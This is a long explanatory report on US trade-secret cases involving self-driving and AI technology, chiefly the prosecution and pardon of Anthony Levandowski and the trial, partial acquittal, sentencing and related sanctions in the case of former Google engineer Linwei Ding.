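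Prosecutors did not show that anyone in China used the PDF. The lead prosecutor, Matt Drake, thought it naive to assume that Xiang had only one copy, but a search of Xiang's Gmail account found no other. Xiang later ran a laboratory at the institute and a farming startup, Shuxi, whose work closely resembled The Climate Corporation's. The resemblance is suspicious, but a specialist with nine years in the field might well have founded a similar company without the PDF. Lei Tian, who had supervised Xiang's doctorate, told the FBI that there was nothing worth stealing because Monsanto had not yet made the technology work.

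### Which of the stolen assets were AI

The Justice Department called the Nutrient Optimizer a predictive algorithm, and a company selling it today might well advertise it as AI, but it was probably not a trained model. Clayton quoted the indictment, which described its foundation as a "point-based biogeochemical process model". In such a model, scientists write equations for how water, heat and nutrients move through soil, and a computer calculates the result for a particular field. They may adjust some constants to fit measurements, but the equations come from soil science. Xiang had a description of the model, which another team would have had to turn into a working program.

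WeRide's ten alleged secrets were source code for building detailed maps, locating a car on them and choosing what it should do. WeRide used state machines for the last task, which set out how the car should behave in each kind of situation. Much of this code was conventional programming, although most engineers would call the whole driving system AI. The list did not include trained weights.

Autopilot is the clearest example of AI in the three cases, because it used neural networks to recognise lanes and other vehicles. Tesla accused Cao of copying source code, not the networks' weights, although a collection of 300,000 files and directories could easily have included weights. Without them, XPeng would have had to train its own networks, and it had far fewer cars on the road than Tesla collecting driving data.

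## The prosecution, sentence and pardon of Anthony Levandowski, 2019 to 2021

Levandowski faced prison, unlike the engineers whom Tesla and WeRide sued in civil court, where the worst outcome was a large payment. A federal grand jury in San Jose indicted him on 15 August 2019, eighteen months after Waymo and Uber settled. The case went to Judge Alsup, who had referred the matter to prosecutors in 2017.

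The indictment had 33 counts of theft and attempted theft under section 1832, each for a single file. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the charges in *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019), in which Anderson said, "Theft is not innovation." Levandowski's lawyers answered that he had stolen nothing.

### Charging him without proof of use

Section 1832 lists many acts, and the U.S. Department of Justice copied most of them into the indictment: stealing, copying, downloading, uploading, sending and possessing a trade secret. The statute does not list using the secret in a product. If Levandowski copied a secret file, intending to benefit himself or Uber at Google's expense, the crime was complete that day, even if no Uber engineer ever saw the file.

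Levandowski's permission to access the files was also a weak defence. Aleynikov had defeated a computer misuse charge because he was allowed to access the files he took, but an employee's permission to read files for work does not cover taking them to a competitor.

To show intent, prosecutors compared the timing of Levandowski's downloads with that of his dealings with Uber. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2020) includes an upload that had received little attention in the civil case. On 21 December 2015, the day after he met Kalanick at Uber to discuss the purchase, Levandowski uploaded lidar files to his personal Dropbox account. On 4 January he downloaded about five files from Google Drive and met Uber executives, and someone at the meeting suggested tying the payments for his company to technical goals. The two sides negotiated those payments from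 9 to 12 January. These dates do not prove that he showed anyone at Uber the files, but they make it very hard to believe that he wanted them for his work at Google.

The prosecutors expected the main dispute to be over whether the 33 files were trade secrets. In November and December 2019 the two sides argued over a bill of particulars, which a defendant can request to get a more detailed statement of the charges. The government maintained that each document as a whole was a trade secret.

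The defence had good reason to want more detail. If prosecutors had said that the secret in a drawing was the spacing of its lasers, Levandowski's experts could have replied that anyone who understands optics could work out the spacing, which is roughly what Alsup had told Waymo in 2017. The defence could also have quoted Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server and once called its contents "low-value".

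| Counts | Files | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Layouts of six laser boards for one lidar | How Google arranged the lasers |
| 7–26 | Receiver, laser-pulse and motor designs, and a simulation model | How the electronics worked in detail |
| 27–28 | Presentations on a fibre laser and a lidar engineering problem | What Google's engineers were investigating |
| 29–32 | Instructions for calibrating, tuning and testing lidar | How to get a finished sensor working properly |
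| 33 | The project's weekly updates | Google's goals, and the problems it had already solved |

The trade secret claims for some of the technical files look open to challenge. Three of the files, for example, showed circuits built around a flip-flop, a standard component that stores a single bit. Google's particular circuits could still have been secret and valuable, but prosecutors would have had to persuade a jury of that for each file.

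### The plea to count 33

In March 2020, Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to the last of the 33 counts, which concerned a spreadsheet called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", and prosecutors agreed to drop the rest. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*, he admitted that the spreadsheet was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it after resigning. He also accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million.

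The status report ran to 61 pages and listed the team's quarterly goals, along with a great many technical problems that engineers had run into and solved. A competitor can use that kind of information whatever its own lidar looks like, whereas the design of a laser board is most useful to someone building nearly the same board.

The spreadsheet was also the easiest of the 33 files to defend as a trade secret, because another company might arrive at the same laser spacing independently, but not at Google's schedule. Levandowski downloaded the spreadsheet on 11 January 2016, while negotiating what Uber would pay for progress on lidar, which made the evidence of intent unusually good.

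Prosecutors went further and argued that he had used it. They said it was easy to imagine him consulting Google's goals while negotiating his own with Uber. That is plausible, but the date they gave for his last access, 24 February, does not support it, because Uber and Ottomotto had signed their draft terms two days earlier. Prosecutors also suggested that he might have looked up solutions to technical problems while getting Ottomotto running. That fits the date better, but they gave no example.

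The agreed loss affected Levandowski's likely sentence more than dropping 32 counts did. Dropping the counts cut the theoretical maximum from 330 years to 10, but no first offender was going to get anywhere near 330 years, and a judge can take the conduct behind dismissed counts into account. The agreed loss produced a guideline range of 24 to 30 months. With a loss of $10 million, the range would have been 46 to 57 months even after credit for pleading guilty. The indictment put Google's investment in custom lidar at "millions of dollars", so a loss of that size was plausible if Alsup had been willing to measure it by development costs.

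Because Levandowski pleaded guilty, prosecutors avoided a long contest between expert witnesses, and no judge or jury decided whether the other 32 files were trade secrets.

### What each side asked for

Before the sentencing, a probation officer reported to the judge on the offence and the defendant. Levandowski asked for the paragraphs about his negotiations with Uber to be removed. He objected that, without a trial, nobody had cross-examined the witnesses or proved the allegations, though he did not say the paragraphs were inaccurate. According to Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020), he urged Alsup to reject the "sinister narrative" that he had stolen secrets worth billions to enrich himself and Uber, and to sentence him only for the spreadsheet.

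The prosecutors called this position "rather incredible", and on the law they were right. A sentencing judge can consider almost any information about a defendant's conduct, and generally need only find that a fact is more likely than not to be true. The negotiations were also relevant to the count Levandowski had admitted, because they helped explain why he took the spreadsheet. His objection would have been stronger if prosecutors had asked Alsup to assume that all 14,000 files were trade secrets, but their guideline calculation did not depend on that assumption.

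Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison, three years of supervised release and the $40,000 fine that the probation officer had recommended. The defence asked for 12 months of home confinement and a $95,000 fine. Under its proposal, Levandowski would also do community service and give 12 speeches to aspiring engineers about his crime, according to Reuters' *US prosecutors seek 27 months imprisonment for former Uber self driving head*. His lawyers argued that his health made prison too dangerous during the pandemic, as FreightWaves' *Former Uber exec sentenced to 18 months for trade secret theft* reported.

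Some of Levandowski's supporters had written to Alsup that a long sentence might discourage engineers in Silicon Valley from changing jobs. The prosecutors answered with a list of people who had left the same Google project without any trouble from Google or the police. Sebastian Thrun had founded the online education company Udacity, Jiajun Zhu was running the robotics company Nuro, and Chris Urmson was chief executive of Aurora, another self-driving company. This is a good answer to the general worry about mobility. It does not help an engineer who is unsure whether an old file on a home computer could lead to a charge, but Levandowski's case was much clearer than that.

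The prosecutors also described the colleagues who followed Levandowski to Ottomotto as victims, a group the civil case had largely ignored. Some had believed they were going to build a company from the ground up, but later learned that he had always planned to sell it to Uber and that they were part of what he was selling.

### Alsup's sentence

On 4 August 2020 Levandowski formally pleaded guilty, and Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, nine months less than prosecutors wanted and six months below the bottom of the guideline range. Alsup also imposed the $95,000 fine that the defence had proposed and, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, three years of supervised release. Levandowski had already agreed to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution, which covered what Waymo and Google had spent helping the investigation, not the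 value of the secrets.

According to Courthouse News, Alsup told the defence at the hearing that probation would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets". He imagined someone in Levandowski's position a few years later, deciding whether to take files and start a competing company. Alsup believed that most such people, who might never get caught, would take the risk if the worst that could happen was a year at home.

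Alsup also called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. That is hard to reconcile with an agreed loss of at most $1.5 million, about 0.2 percent of the $680 million price reported for Otto. He was evidently thinking of the thousands of files and of what was at stake between the two companies. The parties had negotiated the loss figure, and it is a poor measure of either.

One of Levandowski's lawyers, Ismail Ramsey, argued that the government had no evidence that Ottomotto or Uber had used the stolen secrets. Alsup called this a stretch but accepted much of it. He thought it was probably true that Uber's design was going to differ from Waymo's, and that much of the material had turned out not to be very relevant. No court ever ruled on whether Uber used Waymo's secrets, and Alsup had handled both cases, so his view, which favours Uber, is probably the best informed opinion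 on the lidar files.

But Alsup thought the files would have been useful to a competitor, and compared them to the other team's game plan, which any football coach would love to have. The comparison fits the weekly updates far better than it fits a circuit drawing.

Alsup also adopted the defence's idea that Levandowski give speeches, but chose the title himself, "Why I Went to Federal Prison". He did not want Levandowski to begin his prison sentence until the pandemic was under control, even if that took a year, and set the next court date for 9 February 2021.

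### The pardon

Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski on 20 January 2021, his last day in office and 169 days after the sentencing. Levandowski served none of his 18-month sentence. DisputeSoft and CCJ's *Self-driving icon Anthony Levandowski receives presidential pardon* report that the pandemic was still delaying his prison term.

The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) announced 73 pardons and 70 shortened sentences. In one short paragraph, it explained that Levandowski was pardoned because he had led Google's work on self-driving technology, had "paid a significant price" and planned to use his talents for the public good. It named 13 supporters of the pardon, including the investor Peter Thiel, the virtual-reality headset developer Palmer Luckey, the former Disney executive Michael Ovitz, and Miles Ehrlich, one of Levandowski's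 defence lawyers.

The paragraph also quotes Alsup calling him a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs". Alsup said this at the hearing where he sentenced Levandowski to prison. The Robot Report printed the compliment next to Alsup's refusal to give a "green light" to future thieves, which the White House left out. Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski* pointed out that the statement also omitted the 33 original charges. The statement said only that he had pleaded guilty to "a single criminal count arising from civil litigation".

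That phrase is misleading because the theft took place more than a year before Waymo's lawsuit, although the investigation grew out of that suit. The claim that he had paid a significant price is more defensible, though very little of it came from the criminal case.

### The $179 million debt

Google had started arbitration against Levandowski on 28 October 2016. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Uber's Former Self-Driving Chief Has to Pay Google $179M*, Google accused him and Lior Ron of breaching their obligations and competing unfairly by forming Otto and luring Google's employees to it. The claims were not about trade secrets, although Google's investigator found the downloads that October.

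The arbitrators sided with Google in December 2019 and awarded it $127 million plus interest and legal fees. Most of this was the $120 million bonus that Google had paid Levandowski, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Uber had suggested in 2017 that he took the files to make sure he received that bonus.

On 4 March 2020 a state court in San Francisco turned the award into a judgment for $179,047,998.64, about 210 times the combined fine and restitution in the criminal case. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the same day, roughly two weeks before he agreed to plead guilty. He had no proceeds from the sale of Otto, because Uber was to pay for the company in stock and, Fortune reported, the deal never paid out.

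When Uber agreed to buy Levandowski's companies in April 2016, it guaranteed, within limits, that an affiliate would cover certain legal claims against him. Levandowski argued that this covered the judgment, and in July 2020 he sued Uber to enforce the guarantee. Uber denied that it owed him anything and accused him of fraud.

Uber also complained that Levandowski had sheltered his wealth from creditors, as FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski's tactics to protect wealth from creditors* reported. The bankruptcy judge, Hannah Blumenstiel, said she viewed many of his transactions just before the filing with "an incredibly jaundiced eye".

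The three sides settled on 10 February 2022, four days before a ten-day trial was due to start. Levandowski's lawyers described the terms in Keller Benvenutti Kim's *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022):

- Uber would pay Google directly, and would pay another $2 million to the bankruptcy estate. The parties blacked out the amount for Google in the public copy of the *Settlement Agreement* (2022).
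- Most of Levandowski's property would go into a trust, which would sell it to pay his creditors.
- He personally guaranteed that Google would receive between $25 million and $30 million, and the bankruptcy would not release him from this.
- A charitable trust would give back the $7 million he had put into it in December 2016, two months after Google began the arbitration.
- He could protect $1 million of his retirement account, plus another $1 million for every $10 million that Google received from the account or the trust.

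Blumenstiel approved the bankruptcy plan on 21 April 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Wins Approval of Bankruptcy Plan, Google Deal* (2022), but a dispute over tax remained. If someone else pays off your debt, the payment can count as your income, and the tax authorities said this applied to Uber's payment to Google. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Blumenstiel returned to the question after a district court threw out her first ruling. She held that the payment was taxable income for Levandowski, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Payment in Engineer Bankruptcy Carries Tax Bill, Judge Says* (2025). The tax could be very large, but nobody outside the case can calculate it without knowing what Uber paid.

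### Back in the industry, and the lesson for other engineers

Levandowski co-founded Pronto, a company developing self-driving systems for trucks, in 2018. He stepped down as chief executive after the indictment and returned to the post in September 2021, eight months after the pardon. By 2022 Pronto had turned from motorways to places such as quarries, where a driverless truck meets far less traffic. The settlement with Google allowed him to stop the trust from taking certain actions over his investment in Pronto while he still owed Google money under his personal guarantee.

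Within six years of taking the files, Levandowski was running a self-driving company again, without having spent a day of his sentence in prison. That might encourage other engineers to do the same. The prosecutors had a point when they warned that without prison the penalty could become a cost of doing business. A new employer can pay an engineer's fine or cover a judgment against him, as Uber eventually did in part, but it cannot serve his prison sentence, which is the penalty the pardon removed for Levandowski.

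Even so, the pardon is probably the worst guide to what would happen to the next defendant. Very few engineers have friends who can get a president's attention, and nobody copying files in 2015 could have counted on a pardon. Zhang, the former Apple engineer, was sentenced to 120 days three years after Levandowski was pardoned.

The arbitration debt hurt Levandowski much more than the criminal case did, and the pardon could not cancel it because pardons don't cover private debts. The debt should frighten anyone hoping to repeat his career move, but it is a poor deterrent to theft in particular. Google won the money over his competing company and his recruitment of Google staff, so he might well have owed it even if he had taken no files. The debt was also so large only because Google could demand back a $120 million bonus it had paid him, and almost no engineer has such a bonus.

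For an ordinary engineer, the prosecution is the most informative of the three. It led to a felony conviction and a prison sentence for downloading a spreadsheet, without proof that a competitor had used it. But it could not make detection more likely, and Google had taken 299 days to find the downloads.

Engineers might learn more from Urmson, who had worked on the same Google project and left without ending up in court. In December 2020, while Levandowski was waiting to go to prison, Uber sold the self-driving unit he had run to Urmson's company, Aurora.

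## Federal enforcement from the China Initiative to the Ding case, 2018 to 2026

Zhang, Chen, Wang and Xiang had all taken or were seeking work with Chinese employers when they left. For most of the years that prosecutors pursued them, the Justice Department was running the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related offences linked to China. Critics said the programme led investigators to suspect people because of their ancestry, and the department ended it in February 2022. Three months later Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, began copying documents about the computers Google uses to train its AI models, and he was later prosecuted.

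### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018. Under it, federal prosecutors were to give priority to trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China. They were also to look for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities and laboratories who might pass technology to China without being spies in the usual sense. The initiative was unusual for a Justice Department programme because it was organised around a country rather than a type of crime.

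On the day of the announcement, the department also made public a large trade secret case against the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and the Chinese state-backed chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, which it accused of stealing memory chip designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, and prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges against it. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of all charges in February 2024.

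The cases that caused the most anger did not involve trade secrets. Prosecutors charged academics with fraud or false statements for failing to tell a US university or funding agency about their links to Chinese institutions. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.

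The department published examples of its China Initiative cases but never defined what made a case part of the programme. The share of cases that concerned trade secrets and the overall conviction rate therefore depend heavily on which cases one counts.

Asian American civil rights groups and many scientists accused the Justice Department of ethnic profiling. They argued that prosecutors told to find Chinese espionage would look hardest at people with Chinese names and treat ordinary paperwork errors as signs of something worse. The department replied that it charged people for what they had done, and that the Chinese government was trying to acquire American technology illegally. Both could be true, because an official who applies the same standard to every case can still produce a skewed set of prosecutions if the cases that reach them are skewed.

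Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022 after a review. He said he had found no sign that bias had influenced decisions to prosecute, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one label had fed a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He replaced the initiative with a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and promised closer supervision of cases about research grants.

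That promise mattered mostly to academics. Olsen did not propose to bring fewer trade secret cases, and Xiang's went ahead to sentencing that April.

### What Ding copied from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges against him, he uploaded Google's information to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

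Ding copied text from Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those to his own Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said he got past Google's data loss prevention system this way. Such systems usually look for files that carry a confidentiality label or match a document the company has registered, and text pasted into a note loses its label and original file name. Uploading the files to one of Google's own services probably also helped him avoid detection.

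The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 25 documents a week, too slow to set off an alarm meant to catch a sudden burst like Zhang's.

The material described how Google turns thousands of chips into a single machine. A large AI model is too big for one chip to train, so the chips divide the work and constantly exchange results. If they spend a third of their time waiting for one another, 10,000 chips do the work of about 6,700. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen secrets covered most of what Google had built to deal with such problems:

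- the architecture of its custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics processors
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that coordinates thousands of them
- the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed for fast communication inside its data centres

The 14,000 pages did not include a trained model, and using them would still have required chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. But a company that already had those things could have used the pages to avoid years of mistakes. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, so American competitors might also have found them useful.

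Ding became involved with two Chinese companies during the period of the uploads. On about 13 June 2022, three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and attended meetings there to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

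The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes Ding pitching Zhisuan on stage in November 2023 at a Beijing event run by the startup investor MiraclePlus. In a document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand processor cards, Zhisuan wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China.

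Google seems to have caught Ding only that December, about 19 months after his first upload. Google had taken about ten months to find Levandowski's download.

### From four charges to fourteen

FBI agents and police searched Ding's home early one Saturday, before prosecutors had charged him. Judge Vince Chhabria, who had earlier handled Tesla's lawsuit against Cao, described the search in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025). Eighteen officers came, and when nobody answered, they broke down the door with a battering ram. At least one pointed a gun at Ding. They handcuffed him and put him in a police car, where agents removed the handcuffs. Agents then questioned him in a car for about three hours without telling him of his right to remain silent.

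The government argued that Ding had not been in custody, since the agents had told him he was not under arrest and was "free". "Free to do what?" Chhabria asked. He excluded Ding's statements from the trial but allowed the contents of his devices, because Ding had given the agents his passwords voluntarily and knowing the password to one's own phone is not evidence of a crime.

The agents also took his passport but assured him he could still take his planned trip to China. In 2018, agents who searched Weibao Wang's home had left him able to travel, and he flew to Guangzhou that night.

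On 5 March 2024, a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of theft of trade secrets. Olsen, who had closed the China Initiative two years before, credited the Disruptive Technology Strike Force when he announced the case. Ismail Ramsey, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, also announced it. As one of Levandowski's defence lawyers in 2020, Ramsey had argued that nobody had used the stolen files, an argument Ding's lawyers would soon make against his office.

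The Justice and Commerce Departments had set up the strike force in February 2023, a year after the China Initiative ended. Its official purpose is to keep critical technology away from "authoritarian regimes and hostile nation-states", with no country named.

In February 2025 the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* added economic espionage to the charges against Ding. It listed seven counts under section 1831 and seven under section 1832, one of each for every category of secret. This raised his theoretical maximum sentence from 40 years to 175. The search warrant had mentioned economic espionage before the first indictment, so investigators had considered the charge from the start, before the change of president in January 2025.

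Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the new counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, holding that section 1831 does not require a foreign government's involvement, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. The Second Circuit (2024) had already reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Zheng*, upholding an engineer's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Prosecutors only had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

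### The trial

The trial took place in January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Of the 1,255 documents, the government relied on 105, about one in twelve.

In closing arguments reported by Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more of Google's documents when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail. The government's experts had testified that the documents would let a competitor "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars building.

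Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, answered, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." By Fondo's account, Ding talked for months about things he never did, and the government was asking jurors to guess what he might have done later.

Fondo's argument was not a complete defence to the theft counts, which, as in Levandowski's case, did not require proof of use, but it holds up fairly well as a description of the harm. The government proved that Ding took the documents, kept them and boasted to investors about what he could build. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* reported that Ding was accused of sharing the material with two Chinese firms, but the jury convicted him of taking it.

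Fondo also argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. He said nobody at Google seemed to understand its system for labelling documents.

Apple had let about 2,700 people into its car project's databases, and even that was too many to watch closely. Google had given about sixty times as many people access to documents that its own witnesses for the government described as the product of a decade's work. Engineers can solve problems faster when they can read one another's designs, but every employee with access could leak them.

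On 29 January the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction anywhere on economic espionage charges related to AI. The jury evidently accepted that a document can be a trade secret even if a company's whole workforce can read it, as long as outsiders cannot. This helps AI companies that want to sue or seek prosecution, but it gives them little legal reason to restrict internal access.

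### Why the espionage convictions fell

Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial in February 2026. In June, Chhabria denied the request on the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quoted his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Chhabria postponed deciding whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

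The government had evidence that he did, but all of it dated from after he had finished uploading the files. In autumn 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international standard in computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he hoped to work with two state-controlled entities on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

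| When | What Ding did | What he intended, on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded Google's documents to his own account | To benefit himself and a company |
| September to December 2023 | Applied to the talent plan and sought work with state bodies | To do business with the Chinese government |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the documents from his account to his own laptop | Possibly both |

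A defendant must have the required intent when committing the crime. Someone who steals a car to sell it, and months later decides to give it to a friend, did not steal it for the friend. To sustain the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show either that Ding already had the Chinese government in mind when he uploaded the documents, or that he committed another theft in December.

The prosecutors argued both theories. Casey Boome, another of the prosecutors, said that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022 and carried it out later. Chhabria called this a "real stretch". For the December theory, the prosecutors argued that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that, at a hearing in May, Chhabria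 doubted that moving already stolen files to a different device was a theft at all. He also thought that the prosecutors had never presented that theory to the jury.

The prosecutors might have had a better option in another part of Section 1831, cited in the superseding indictment, which makes it a crime to possess a secret while knowing that someone stole it. Ding still had the documents in autumn 2023, when he was courting state bodies, so the prosecutors could have asked the jury to consider what he intended then. At trial they tied the theft to the uploads instead. Fondo said in June that the prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences", which may well be right.

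Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties, and that nothing suggested Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence showed only that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

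The last remark is the weakest part of his reasoning. An engineer who makes money by building a government a supercomputer also benefits that government, and presumably knows it. The timing supports the result much better. If Ding had sent the talent plan application in April 2022 instead of late 2023, it is hard to see how Chhabria could have overturned the verdict.

Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), two defence lawyers, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. This makes sense in Ding's case, because prosecutors were asking the jury to believe in a plan that had lasted since 2022, and he did not behave as if he had one. Oddly, it means that a careful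 thief, though harder to catch, is easier to convict of espionage than a disorganized one.

The espionage charges required prosecutors to prove what Ding intended or knew during the theft. Chhabria had held a year before the ruling that they did not need to prove Ding was working for China. Some coverage overstated the ruling, including The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which said that prosecutors had failed to prove he was.

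### The sentence

Without the espionage counts, the main question at sentencing was how much Google had lost. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that the defence put the actual loss at zero and said prosecutors could not show Ding intended any financial harm. That would make the guideline range 0 to 6 months. The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution.

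Valuing the secrets by development cost would have led to a very different sentencing range. If Chhabria had valued them at $10 million, the loss table then in force would have added 20 levels, and a first offender convicted at trial would have faced 63 to 78 months. Google certainly spent far more than that on its AI chips and data centres.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay Google about $189,000 in restitution. That sum looks more like the cost of helping with an investigation, which is what Levandowski's restitution covered, than the value of any technology. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology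 for Chinese startup* (2026) reported $25,000, so one figure probably has a missing or extra zero.

Ding's sentence of one day less than a year could keep him in prison longer than a sentence of a year and a day would. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on sentences of more than a year, so a judge who wants to be lenient often imposes a year and a day, which can mean about ten months in prison. But Ding is not a US citizen, and under immigration law a theft offence with a sentence of at least one year can count as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Chhabria may have had this in mind.

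Both sides have appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was challenging his conviction, and the Justice Department is trying to restore the espionage counts. Restoring them would not require a second trial, because the appeals court would only be reinstating the jury's guilty verdicts.

The appeals court will look at the evidence afresh, in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and ask whether any rational juror could have convicted. This standard, which The Next Web called demanding, mainly makes it harder to defend the judge's decision to overturn the verdict. The prosecutors have a reasonable chance on what Ding intended in 2022, but they will find it harder to defend a theory about December 2023 that they did not clearly argue at trial. If they win, Chhabria will have to sentence Ding again.

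### Sanctions on Zhisuan and its investors

On 19 October 2026, seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) named them as Zhisuan, three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus, and MiraclePlus's management company. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which lets the government penalise foreign people and companies involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, freezes any property the entities have under US control. Americans may not invest significant amounts in them, or do business with them except to import goods. Payments and currency trades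 that involve them may not pass through the US financial system. A temporary licence allows people to wind down existing dealings.

Sanctions were much easier for the government than a prosecution, because it did not have to convince a jury or prove what anyone had intended towards the Chinese state. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the State Department found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding had been uploading documents since May 2022, so only about the last four months of his uploads clearly fall within that period. The department has not publicly explained how Zhisuan benefited from documents that, according to Ding's lawyers, nobody ever used. It is easier to show that Zhisuan knowingly engaged in theft, since Ding was founding the company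 at the time.

The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. It invested in a founder who advertised his experience with Google's systems and said he could replicate them. A cautious investor would have asked how, but MiraclePlus could have invested without knowing that he had stolen documents. Two of the sanctioned partnerships appear from their English names to be funds that hold Chinese currency, so losing access to dollars may not hurt them much. American investors and companies will probably still avoid MiraclePlus, and other Chinese investors may start asking engineers from American companies where their technology came from.

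China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. It said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

Prosecutors could imprison an engineer in California, but they had long struggled to reach foreign companies through the courts because those companies can ignore a summons for years. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its economic espionage case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years. The law firm Sidley observed in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* that criminal court is often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result against a foreign competitor, and pointed to lawsuits and economic measures as alternatives.

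### How much had changed since the China Initiative

The Ding case differs greatly from the prosecutions of academics that discredited the China Initiative. Ding stole trade secrets on a large scale, lied to his employer and hid what he was doing. Chhabria, who was openly sceptical of the government, still found the evidence on the theft counts overwhelming.

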